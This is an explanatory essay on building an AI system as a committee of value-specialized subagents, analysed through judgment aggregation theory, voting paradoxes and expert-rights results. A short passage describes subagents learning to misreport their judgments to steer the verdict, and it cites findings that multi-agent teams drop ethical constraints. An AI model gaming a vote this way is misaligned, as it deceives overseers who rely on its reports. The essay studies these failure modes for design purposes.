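# Can a committee of value-specialized subagents yield coherent aligned behavior?

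## What the committee is and what it must deliver

An AI assistant has to respect several values at once. Its developers want it to help the user, avoid harming anyone else and obey the law, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. One proposal for such cases is to build the system as a committee. Each important value gets its own subagent, or specialist, which judges proposed actions by that value, and a voting rule combines their judgments into one decision. How well this can work is partly an engineering question, but much of it falls under social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes or judgments into collective ones. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with electorates, courts and expert panels in mind, but its theorems apply equally when the voters are programs.

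The more familiar way to give a language model values is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that gives every response a single score, and they train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that where people disagree, fitting one score settles the trade-offs among their values without showing how. Under idealised conditions (unlimited comparisons, and a free choice of score for each response), the standard method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would, a voting rule that here orders responses by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. A single reward model therefore already contains a voting rule, and the case for a committee is largely a case for making that rule explicit.

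*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a definition of a value that fits what a specialist computes. It defines a value as a pair of functions that each take an action and a context. One function rates performing the action on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other rates not performing it. The two ratings can't both be positive or both be negative, so no value can approve of both helping at a road accident and driving past. Many of the theorems about committees require a yes or no instead of a rating.

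### Some existing designs

The idea has a precursor in moral philosophy. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asked how people should act if they don't know which moral theory is correct, and suggested an imaginary parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability a person gives it, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed this proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favour "proportional chances voting", under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so that even a small party is worth bargaining with. As Bostrom had already suggested, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

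Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing a meal at a restaurant. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on pork. Under the theory she finds most likely, she should order the pork pie. The option most likely to be permissible, at 50%, is linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, which few delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose. This result is tentative because it comes from imagining how the bargaining would go rather than from a formula.

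Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler turned the metaphor into an architecture for language models, the Automated Parliament. Each delegate stands for one perspective (in their moral version, deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics) and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer to the question at hand. A modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory better while keeping them acceptable to the rest, and the answers travel round the circle until every modifier has worked on every answer except its own delegate's. Each delegate's evaluator then gives each finished answer a score between 0 and 1. The answer with the highest weighted total wins:

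S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + … + wₙsₙ(A)

Here sⱼ(A) is the score from evaluator j, and wⱼ is the designer's credence in that evaluator's theory. In training, a modifier earns a bonus for producing the top-scoring answer, but only if its own evaluator still rates that answer above a threshold. Without the threshold, a modifier could earn the bonus with an answer that scores well with the other evaluators but poorly under its own theory. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, not the bargaining half of the design.

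*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) uses a simpler committee. It tests whether language models can tell when to go along with a request at work. A policy specialist checks whether the request breaks rules or exceeds someone's authority, a hidden-harm specialist looks for damage that would come later, and an oversight specialist considers whether a higher authority should decide. They judge separately; if they disagree, each sees the others' opinions and may revise its own. Another language model, the Final Responder, reads the results and cooperates, refuses or escalates. There is no explicit voting rule, so how the opinions are weighted depends on the Final Responder, which for several models gave a lone specialist more weight than a majority vote would.

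Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion*, combine their subagents' answers almost entirely by arithmetic. They fine-tune five copies of one model, one each for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and split the five answers into single moral claims. A classifier scores each claim on each value, and formulas average the scores or the rankings that the scores imply. But to choose among the 26 possible groupings of two or more values, they compare the results with a human-revised answer, which an assistant in ordinary use would not have.

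### Why divide the values up

The oldest argument for a committee is that it keeps any one value from taking over. Bostrom wanted to avoid the extremism of letting a favourite theory dictate every action. Newberry and Ord make this argument against the main rival method, which scores each option under every theory, multiplies each score by the theory's probability and adds up the results. Under that method, a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate someone's choices even if they thought it almost certainly false, because its numbers are so large. In a parliament, a theory's power depends on its number of delegates, which doesn't increase when the theory assigns higher stakes.

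This argument doesn't apply to every design called a parliament. Automated Parliaments add up weighted scores, which is the rival method under Newberry and Ord's own classification. They keep a fanatical theory in check by requiring every score to lie between 0 and 1.

A committee also keeps disagreement visible. A single score of 0.6 could reflect mild approval from every subagent or a sharp split between them, and an auditor can't tell which. With separate judgments, the auditor can see that the Harm-avoidance subagent objected and was overruled. Ouwerx and colleagues add that a model would find it harder to game several evaluators than one. That seems right if the evaluators don't share blind spots, but their own trial used a single language model at a time to supply the scores for all three moral theories.

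Shared blind spots also weaken the hope that the other members can outvote a faulty one. The classical support for that hope is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it, if each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, then a majority is right more often than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority about 90% of the time. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how far language models depart from independence. Between models from different families they found error correlations of roughly 0.6, and between repeated samples from one model the correlation was close to 1. In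 their simplified model, the error rate of an ever larger majority falls only to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ the correlation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 that comes to about 14%, against 20% for one voter alone.

Correlation aside, the jury theorem applies to voters who all answer the same question of fact with some competence. If Harm-avoidance is the only member competent to judge harm, the others can outvote it when it is right as easily as when it malfunctions.

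### The request example

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant for a colleague's home address to return some borrowed tools. The case raises three yes/no questions. Is the requester entitled to what they are asking for (p)? Is the risk to others acceptable (q)? Should the assistant comply (r)? The designer's rule is that the assistant should comply if and only if the requester is entitled and the risk is acceptable, or r ↔ (p ∧ q). All three specialists accept this rule. They answer as follows.

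| Specialist | p: entitled? | q: risk acceptable? | r: comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | yes | yes | yes |
| Harm-avoidance | yes | no | no |
| Lawfulness | no | yes | no |

The Harm-avoidance and Lawfulness subagents both favor refusing, but for different reasons. Harm-avoidance accepts that staff are allowed to look up addresses, but treats this person's possible misuse of one as a reason to refuse. Lawfulness rates the danger as low but judges that the privacy rules forbid the lookup.

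The table can be described in the standard terms of judgment aggregation, the part of social choice theory that deals with logically connected questions. The *agenda* is the set of propositions at issue and their negations, here {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, r, ¬r}, where ¬ means "not". A *judgment set* is one member's answers, such as {p, ¬q, ¬r} for Harm-avoidance. A judgment set is *complete* if it includes either p or ¬p, and likewise for every other proposition at issue. It is *consistent* if everything in it can be true together, given the designer's constraint. Three yes/no questions have eight complete sets of answers, and four of these are consistent: yes to everything, and the three in which the answer to p, q, or both is no and the answer to r is therefore no. A *profile* is the list of all members' judgment sets, shown in the body of the table. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns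 each profile into a judgment set for the committee.

A function in this sense is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, and it need not be written down as instructions. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) count even the informal ways animal herds settle on a direction as functions. The Final Responder in DiscernBench is almost an aggregation rule of this kind, but it sees the request itself as well as the specialists' opinions. Dietrich and List also show how to drop the assumption that everyone accepts the same constraint, by putting the constraint on the agenda as one more question.

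With four consistent judgment sets and three specialists, there are 4³ = 64 possible profiles. There are 4⁶⁴ rules, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, that assign one of the four consistent sets to each profile. Most are absurd (some make the committee comply only when every specialist objects), so a designer needs requirements for choosing among them.

### Three demands

The committee's judgments should be consistent for every profile of opinions that could arise, since nobody can say in advance which profiles a stream of requests will produce. Dietrich and List call this requirement collective rationality. The moral parliament fails a similar requirement. Newberry and Ord concede that in separate sittings it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which they regard as a major theoretical defect. Bundling many decisions into one sitting reduces the problem but makes the combined decision too complicated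 to work out.

A specialist should also gain nothing by misreporting, that is, by giving an answer other than the one it reaches. In the example, the lawfulness specialist judges the risk acceptable but favours refusal, and under some rules it could secure the refusal by reporting that the risk is unacceptable. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards a specialist whenever the final verdict suits its value reinforces whatever reports bring that verdict about. Newberry and Ord can avoid the problem by stipulating that their imaginary delegates don't know the real voting rule. Ouwerx and colleagues also want their delegates to believe in the lottery, but their modifiers earn the bonus when an answer gets the highest total score, so the modifiers would learn from that rule instead.

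The committee must also be able to act. A rule that refuses every request is perfectly consistent and can't be manipulated, but it does no useful work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure usefulness alongside ethics because, as they write, "a system that does nothing is trivially aligned". Sheshanarayana and Magar likewise count unjustified refusals and needless escalations as failures, since both hold up legitimate work.

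A rule that always copies Helpfulness meets all three demands. The committee's judgments are consistent because Helpfulness's are, the other specialists can't influence the result by lying, Helpfulness has no reason to lie, and the committee always reaches a verdict. Social choice theorists call this a dictatorship, and it defeats the purpose of having a committee. The hard question is how far a rule can move away from dictatorship and still meet all three demands.

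### Coherent is not yet aligned

A committee that met the demands while giving every specialist a real say would be coherent, but it could still be misaligned, meaning that it does things people would not want on reflection. An auditor can check consistency using only the committee's answers and the designer's constraint. Checking whether the answers are right requires an outside standard, so Dietrich and List treat tracking the truth as a separate challenge from avoiding inconsistency and manipulation.

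The simplest way for the committee to go wrong is to leave out a value. Suppose the colleague had asked the company to keep the address private. If no specialist represents privacy and no question on the agenda concerns it, all three specialists may answer yes to every question, and the committee would then hand over the address under any sensible voting rule. Ouwerx and colleagues give the example of a developer who rewards a model for conversational text, forgets about politeness and gets profanity. Splitting the reward among several evaluators would not have helped unless one of them assessed politeness.

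A specialist can also misjudge the value it is responsible for. Abia and colleagues describe two people who both put security first, but one takes it to mean widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A Security specialist has to choose one of these readings or something in between, and the committee will then apply that choice faithfully, even to people who hold the opposite view of security.

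Well-behaved subagents also don't guarantee a well-behaved committee. Shen and colleagues found that teams of models followed their developer's behaviour guidelines less closely than the same model working alone, partly because subagents busy with narrow sub-problems dropped the ethical constraints on the whole task. Those teams divided the work by task, so the finding is only indirect evidence about a committee divided by value. But a specialist that considers only lawfulness is narrow by design, and when a concern falls between two specialists' remits, it isn't obvious which of them would raise it.

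## Choosing the questions: when majority votes contradict each other

A committee of equals can contradict itself if it follows the obvious rule of deciding each question by majority vote, even when every specialist is consistent, as in the request example. Helpfulness and Harm-avoidance judge that the employee is entitled to the address, so the committee accepts p. Helpfulness and Lawfulness judge the risk acceptable, so it accepts q. Harm-avoidance and Lawfulness favour refusing, so it rejects r. The committee has accepted both conditions for complying but decided not to comply, which the designer's rule forbids.

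An assistant that acted only on r would refuse, but nobody could justify the refusal from the committee's answers. Any other component that relied on p and q would work from a different view of the same request.

### From the courtroom to a theorem

This pattern first became well known in law. The scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, one finds only a contract, and one finds only a breach. If the court votes on the two issues and then applies the law, the plaintiff wins, but if it votes directly on damages, the plaintiff loses. This conflict is called the doctrinal paradox. Surveys usually trace it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article, but *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation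 theory* (Mongin, 2012) traces it to a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem affects any group that bases its decisions on reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma. A year later he and Christian List had the judges vote on the legal rule too. All three judges accept the rule, so the court's majority judgments now contradict each other, even if nobody labels some questions as premises (the reasons) and another as the conclusion (the verdict they settle). Mongin objects that judges apply the law and don't vote on it. An AI committee resembles the court in this respect because its designer fixes the link between p, q and r in advance, but the contradiction arises whether the link is fixed or voted on.

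List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It concerns four conditions, and majority voting meets all of them except the consistency part of the second.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets | F is defined for every such (J₁, …, Jₙ) |
| Collective rationality | The committee's own judgment set is always complete and consistent | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is complete and consistent |
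| Anonymity | Exchanging judgment sets between members changes nothing | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)) for every reordering σ |
| Systematicity | If the members who accept φ in one profile are the ones who accept ψ in another, the committee treats φ and ψ alike | If φ ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ ψ ∈ J′ᵢ for every i, then φ ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ ψ ∈ F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ) |

Systematicity combines *independence* and *neutrality*. Independence requires the committee's answer to a question to depend only on the members' answers to that question. Neutrality requires the same standard of support for every answer, so that p needs no more votes than q or ¬p. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) restates the theorem as the result that no rule meets all these conditions if the agenda contains two separate propositions, their conjunction ("p and q") and the negation of that conjunction. The request example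 has such an agenda, since r amounts to "p and q".

Endriss (2016) proves this in *Judgment Aggregation* with a single profile, which for three members is the request example. Two specialists accept p, two accept q and two accept ¬r. Under anonymity and systematicity, answers with equally many supporters must get equal treatment, so the committee accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept ¬p, ¬q and r, and the assistant complies although neither condition holds. Larger committees with an odd number of members fail in the same way. In a committee of five, two might accept both conditions, one only p, one only q and one neither, which again gives p, q and ¬r equal support. With an even number of members, a tied vote on p is enough to cause failure, because p and ¬p then have equal support.

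Giving some specialists, such as Harm-avoidance, extra votes doesn't rule out contradictions unless one of them has enough to win every vote alone. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later showed that without anonymity, the only rules that meet the other three conditions are dictatorships.

### Which agendas are in danger

Whether majority votes can contradict each other depends on how the answers on the agenda constrain one another. A set of answers is *minimally inconsistent* if its members can't all be true together, but dropping any one removes the conflict. For example, {p, q, ¬r} is minimally inconsistent because someone can accept both conditions, or accept one and refuse, but can't accept both and refuse. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved that majority voting among an odd number of members is safe from contradiction exactly when no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more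 than two answers.

If every member is consistent, majority votes cannot accept two answers that contradict each other, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have had to accept both. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so the committee can accept three answers of which any two are compatible but all three are not. In a committee of three, for example, each member can reject a different answer, and every answer then wins by two votes to one.

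Majority voting is therefore safe for unconnected questions and for the steps of a scale. Suppose the specialists vote on whether a risk is at least moderate, at least severe and at least catastrophic. The only possible contradictions are between pairs of answers, such as "severe" and "not even moderate", so the majority answers are always consistent. Majority answers can contradict each other when the designer's rule derives one answer from two or more others, as it will in almost any committee that has to give reasons for its verdicts.

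### Treating yes and no differently

Of the four conditions, systematicity is the easiest to question. Mongin thinks its only advantages are technical, and a designer may well want "the risk is acceptable" to need more support than "the risk is unacceptable". The designer could give up neutrality, keep independence, and add unanimity, a mild condition that requires the committee to give the same answer as the specialists when they all agree. Which voting rules remain possible then depends on the agenda.

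In the request example, we can work out every remaining rule. Under independence, the committee's decision on p depends only on which specialists accept p. Call a group *winning* on p if the committee accepts p when exactly that group does. Suppose A is the group of specialists who accept p, and B is the group who accept q. The specialists who accept r are those in both groups, and a consistent committee accepts r exactly when it accepts both p and q. So the overlap of A and B is winning on r exactly when A is winning on p and B is winning on q.

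Unanimity means that the whole committee wins on every question. Letting B be the whole committee shows that the same groups win on p and r, and a similar argument shows that the same groups win on q and r. So the overlap of any two winning groups also wins, as does any group that contains a winning group. The overlap of all the winning groups is therefore the smallest winning group, and it can't be empty because the committee must reject what everyone rejects. The committee says yes exactly when every member of this smallest group does.

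Three specialists can form seven such groups, so only seven of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ rules counted earlier remain. Three are dictatorships, three require a yes from both members of a particular pair, and the last requires a yes from all three specialists. In the request example, this last rule gives a no on p, q and r, so the answers are consistent and the request is refused. However, under this rule any one specialist can block a request.

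Some surveys leave out the four rules that aren't dictatorships. On the agenda of the court case, the rule that accepts only what everyone accepts meets universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* states that only dictatorships do. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) correctly reports that when premises settle a conclusion, and extra support for an answer can never hurt it, the independent and unanimity-respecting rules are oligarchies with a default. Under such a rule, a fixed group (one person, in a dictatorship) decides if it agrees, and a preset answer stands if it doesn't.

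Even this much freedom disappears if the designer adds an exception. Suppose the assistant should comply if the requester is entitled and *either* the risk is acceptable *or* there is an emergency, with the emergency as a fourth question. The reasoning about overlaps still applies, but the "or" also requires that when two groups combined are winning, at least one of them is winning alone. The whole committee is winning, so dividing it repeatedly into smaller groups must lead to a single specialist who wins alone. Two specialists can't both win alone, because their overlap is empty, so one specialist decides everything.

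Rankings lead to the same result. Suppose the assistant could also forward the employee's message to the colleague, and the specialists rank the three options. Helpfulness prefers handing over the address, then forwarding, then refusing. Harm-avoidance prefers forwarding, then refusing, then handing over the address. Lawfulness prefers refusing, then handing over the address, then forwarding, which it ranks last because it would use two people's data. Majorities now prefer handing over to forwarding, forwarding to refusing, and refusing to handing over. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule must be a dictatorship if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair using only members' rankings of that pair.

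Unlike decisions in the request example, a ranking can't have separate standards for yes and no. Let x > y mean "x is better than y". If a group can secure x > y, it can also secure x > z when everyone agrees that y > z, because the committee's ranking would otherwise be circular. If it can secure x > z, it can secure y > z when everyone agrees that y > x. And if it can secure y > z, it can secure y > x when everyone agrees that z > x. So a group that can secure x > y can also secure the opposite, y > x. The overlap argument again produces a smallest winning group, but if two of its members disagreed about x and y, the committee could rank neither above the other, so the group must have exactly one member.

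An agenda is called *totally blocked* when such chains lead from every answer to every other. The request example is not totally blocked, because accepting p can force a no to q (if the committee also rejects r), but a no never forces a yes. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives the full theorem, which requires total blockedness and a second technical property that the request example has. A designer who asks the specialists whether to approve one proposed action therefore has more options than one who asks them to rank three.

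### Scores instead of votes

The problem remains even if specialists report numbers instead of yes or no. Dietrich and List illustrate this with three experts who estimate a country's workforce productivity, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
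| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's productivity and workforce figures multiply to give that expert's GDP figure. But the median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The averages imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The same mismatch would arise among specialists who estimated the probability of a harm, its severity and its expected size. If the third quantity were the sum of the other two instead of their product, the averages would always be consistent, but the medians still might not be.

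Dietrich and List's first theorem generalises the example. If the agenda contains a conflict that takes three or more variables to produce, no rule can meet all six of the theorem's conditions. Four are universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence, restated for numbers. The fifth, pairwise neutrality, applies when the committee splits into two camps, each backing a complete set of estimates. It requires that the winning camp would still win if the two camps swapped sets. The sixth requires the result to stay the same when a member switches to the committee's own estimates. Taking the median of each variable breaks only collective rationality, while averaging also breaks the sixth condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and a member who moves from 10 to 15 raises it.

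Dietrich and List find independence and the sixth condition the most open to challenge. They ask why the estimate of GDP should ignore what the experts think about productivity and employment. This difficulty does not arise when there is only a single score on a single scale.

### How often the contradiction arises

With three specialists, majorities accept p and q but reject r only when one specialist accepts both conditions, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. There are six ways to assign these judgment sets to the three specialists, so 6 of the 64 possible profiles produce the contradiction, or 9.4% if all profiles are equally likely.

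List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the rate for larger committees on the same assumption. The rate is 21.6% for 11 members and 24.9% for 31, and it approaches 25% as the committee grows. In a large committee, each condition wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both conditions, so r almost always loses.

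The overall rate understates the problem because many profiles have a majority against p or q, and the committee then refuses without contradiction. Majorities accept both conditions in 16 of the 64 profiles, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) are contradictory. If a third condition is added, such as that the employee's identity is confirmed, 64 of the 512 profiles have majorities for all three conditions, and 42 of those 64 (66%) also have a majority for refusing. In the extreme case, each specialist objects to a different condition, so the committee refuses unanimously even though each condition has majority support.

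List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, found that small departures from equal likelihood matter a great deal in large groups. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of accepting both conditions, a 25% chance of accepting only p, a 25% chance of accepting only q, and a 20% chance of accepting neither. The contradiction then arises in 11% of cases with three members but 71% with 101. List calls the paradox likely under plausible conditions. With three members, though, the rate can't exceed 22% in this model, because every member has the same chances of holding each judgment set.

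Value specialists differ in how likely they are to reject each condition, which can push the rate of contradictions far higher. Harm-avoidance is designed to find risks, and Lawfulness to find missing permissions. Suppose that, among requests that pose some risk and are legally doubtful, Helpfulness accepts both conditions in 80% of cases, Harm-avoidance objects only to the risk in 80%, and Lawfulness objects only to the entitlement in 80%. If these tendencies are independent, the contradiction arises in at least 0.8³, or 51%, of such requests. The percentages are invented, but the division of labour is meant to produce this pattern. The rate would fall if specialists also objected to conditions outside their specialty. If Harm-avoidance's worry about risk led it to reject the entitlement condition, p, as well, a majority would reject p and the refusal would be consistent.

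List also considered members who are trying to answer questions that have correct answers. If three members are each right 80% of the time on each condition, and their errors are independent, the contradiction arises in 9.8% of requests that meet both conditions. The rate falls to 2.5% if only one condition holds and 0.6% if neither does. So in this model, contradictions occur mostly on requests the assistant should grant. I expect this to apply only loosely to specialists, who are supposed to be better at one question than the other.

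### When the specialists disagree along one line

List describes one pattern of disagreement, *unidimensional alignment*, that guarantees consistent majority answers. It holds if the members can be ordered in a line such that, for every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, no answer can win a majority without the middle member's support. The majority's answers are therefore the middle member's answers, which are consistent because each member is consistent.

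The request example fails this test. Only Lawfulness rejects p, only Harm-avoidance rejects q, and only Helpfulness accepts r. Each would therefore have to be at an end of the line, which is impossible because there are three of them and only two ends.

A weaker condition, *value restriction*, is also enough. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two answers that no member accepts together. For {p, q, ¬r}, at least one of three positions must be missing from the committee: accepting both conditions, objecting only to the risk, or objecting only to the entitlement. Each of the three specialists holds a different one of these positions, so the committee does not meet the condition.

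For numerical scores the corresponding pattern is *comonotonicity*, which means that the same ordering of the members, from lowest to highest, works for every variable. One member then supplies all the medians, so they are consistent with each other. The GDP experts don't follow this pattern, because Expert 2 gives the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment.

Value specialists might line up in one of these ways if they differed mainly in caution, so that a stricter specialist raised every objection a laxer one did and sometimes more. But a committee divided by value is meant to contain members who object on different grounds. Discussion, such as DiscernBench's round of revision, may bring them closer together, as some theorists of democracy hope it does for citizens. If discussion lines them up fully, though, the committee's answers are those of whoever is in the middle.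 A designer who relied on discussion for consistency would lose much of the disagreement that the committee was set up to provide.

### Checking a committee

An assessor can check the questions before any specialist answers them by listing the combinations of answers that the designer's rule forbids and looking for a conflict that arises only when three or more answers are combined. Three questions have only eight complete combinations, but the number doubles with each added question. Endriss reports that deciding whether an agenda is safe for majority voting belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. A dozen questions can still be checked, but a long policy document turned into hundreds of linked conditions might not be.

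The next step is to test the voting rule itself. For three specialists and the three questions of the request example, the assessor can feed it all 64 profiles. If any result breaks the designer's rule, the committee can contradict itself. If none does, the theorem guarantees that the voting rule violates anonymity or systematicity, and the same 64 results show which:

- Exchange two specialists' judgment sets. If the result changes, the specialists don't have equal power.
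- Find two profiles with the same answers on r but different answers on p or q. If the committee's answer on r differs, its verdict depends on more than the votes for and against complying.
- Compare how many votes it takes to accept p with how many it takes to reject it. If the numbers differ, the rule favours one answer.

If a language model combines the subagents' opinions, as in DiscernBench, the assessor should keep the request fixed, change the opinions, and run each set of opinions several times because the model's output may vary.

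Finally, the assessor can take a sample of real requests, compute the majority answer to each question and count how often the answers conflict. A separate count is useful for requests where majorities accept every condition, because conflicts can be common among these even when the overall rate is low. When the answers conflict, the outcome depends on whether the committee follows the majority's reasons or its verdict. Both counts require every specialist's answer to every question, so a log of final verdicts is not enough.

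## Giving each specialist the last word on its own value

A designer could leave each question to the specialist that knows most about it, instead of taking a majority vote on every one. Lawfulness alone would decide whether the requester is entitled to the address (p), and Harm-avoidance alone would decide whether the risk is acceptable (q). The designer's rule would then turn their answers into a verdict on whether to comply (r).

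This works on the request about the borrowed tools, where majority voting failed. Lawfulness rejects p, Harm-avoidance rejects q, and the assistant refuses. No request can produce a contradiction, because any answer to p is compatible with any answer to q, and the two answers together determine r.

However, the committee can now reach a verdict that every member opposes. Suppose an employee wants to send flowers to a colleague on sick leave and asks for the colleague's home address. Lawfulness finds that company policy allows sharing it, but sees an old harassment complaint in the colleague's file and considers the risk unacceptable. Harm-avoidance rates the risk as low because the complaint was about someone who has since left, but doubts that the policy covers people on leave. Helpfulness shares both doubts. Since Lawfulness decides the policy question and Harm-avoidance decides the risk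 question, the committee shares the address even though all three members would refuse.

| | p: entitled? | q: risk acceptable? | r: comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | no | no | no |
| Harm-avoidance | no | **yes** | no |
| Lawfulness | **yes** | no | no |

Both answers that count, shown in bold, are yes, so the assistant hands over the address, although all three specialists would have refused. If the committee also had to respect its members' unanimous answers, it would have to accept p, q and ¬r together, the same contradiction that majority voting produced on the tools request.

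Majority voting tends to fail when each specialist objects within its own field. Expert control tends to fail when each objects only outside its field, which should be rare if the specialists are good at finding problems in their own fields. In the earlier invented example, where each expert objects only within its own field in 80% of cases, the flowers pattern can arise in at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of requests. If all 64 profiles are equally likely, the pattern arises in 3 of them (4.7%), but the committee complies in only 16, so those 3 make up almost a fifth of its approvals.

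### The theorem behind the example

Dietrich and List's *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (2007) gives a similar example about climate change. An expert committee considers whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold (a), whether emissions above the threshold would lead to global warming (a → b), and whether there will be global warming (b). Half the members are experts on a and the other half on a → b, and each half decides its own question.

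| Question | Experts on a | Experts on a → b |
|---|---|---|
| a: emissions too high? | yes | no |
| a → b: would that cause warming? | no | yes |
| b: warming ahead? | no | no |

The committee accepts a and a → b because the relevant experts do, and these two propositions imply b. Yet every member rejects b.

The general result depends on two definitions. A member i is *decisive* on a set of propositions S if the committee accepts a proposition in S exactly when i does:

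F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∩ S = Jᵢ ∩ S

An agenda is *connected* if every two questions on it are conditionally dependent. Two questions are conditionally dependent if there is an answer to each, and a (possibly empty) set Y of answers from the agenda, such that Y is consistent with either answer alone but not with both. The agenda in the request example is connected. The questions p and q are conditionally dependent because a member can combine ¬r with p or with q but not with both. For the other two pairs, Y can be empty, because answering no to p or to q rules out answering yes to r.

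Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 shows that if the agenda is connected, no aggregation rule that always gives consistent results can meet three conditions together. Two of them, universal domain and unanimity (called the *unanimity principle* in their paper), are the same as before. The third, *minimal rights*, requires at least two members to be decisive on at least one question each.

The proof builds a profile like the one in the flowers request. It starts with two members who each have the last word on a question. Because the agenda is connected, it contains an answer to each question and a set Y that is consistent with either answer alone but not with both together. One member accepts the first answer and Y, the other accepts the second answer and Y, and everyone else agrees with one of them. Each member's judgments are consistent. But the committee must accept both answers because of the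 two members' rights, and all of Y because everyone accepts it, so its judgments are inconsistent.

Unlike List and Pettit's theorem, this theorem doesn't require anonymity or systematicity, and it holds even if the committee can leave questions unanswered. So a designer can't avoid the conflict by counting votes differently on the remaining questions.

Replacing each specialist with a panel doesn't help either. Theorem 2 extends the result to any two subgroups with no members in common, even if a subgroup decides its question only when all its members agree. Five legal models and five risk models could still approve a request that all ten would refuse.

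Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, gives a test for whether a set of rights is consistent. Kretz treats unanimity as one more right, held by the whole committee. The rights are consistent if and only if, for every minimally inconsistent set of answers, any groups with rights to those answers share at least one member. For {p, q, ¬r}, the groups are Lawfulness, Harm-avoidance and the whole committee, which share no member, so the rights are inconsistent.

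The committee could pass the test by requiring Helpfulness's agreement. It would accept p only if Lawfulness and Helpfulness both did, and q only if Harm-avoidance and Helpfulness both did. It would then refuse the flowers request, because Helpfulness rejects both conditions. But Helpfulness could block any request by itself, so a designer might prefer to give this role to a generalist model.

### Sen's original paradox

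Dietrich and List's theorem generalises a result that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen imagined two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. If each has the last word on whether he reads the book or nobody does, society must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this argument to people who rate a language model's outputs during training. Kretz notes that several critics reject Sen's account of rights because a right to choose what one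 reads is a right to act, not a right to fix society's ranking. This criticism has less force against expert rights in a committee, because a specialist's right there is a power to fix the group's answer.

### Probabilities and arguments

Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, extends the paradox to committees that combine probabilities. Suppose Lawfulness, the expert on p, gives p a probability of 90% and q 10%, while Harm-avoidance, the expert on q, gives p 10% and q 90%. All three specialists put the probability that p and q both hold at 10%. If the committee adopts each expert's figure for its own question, p and q each get 90%. The probability that both hold must then be at least 80%, so the committee can't also adopt the unanimous 10%.

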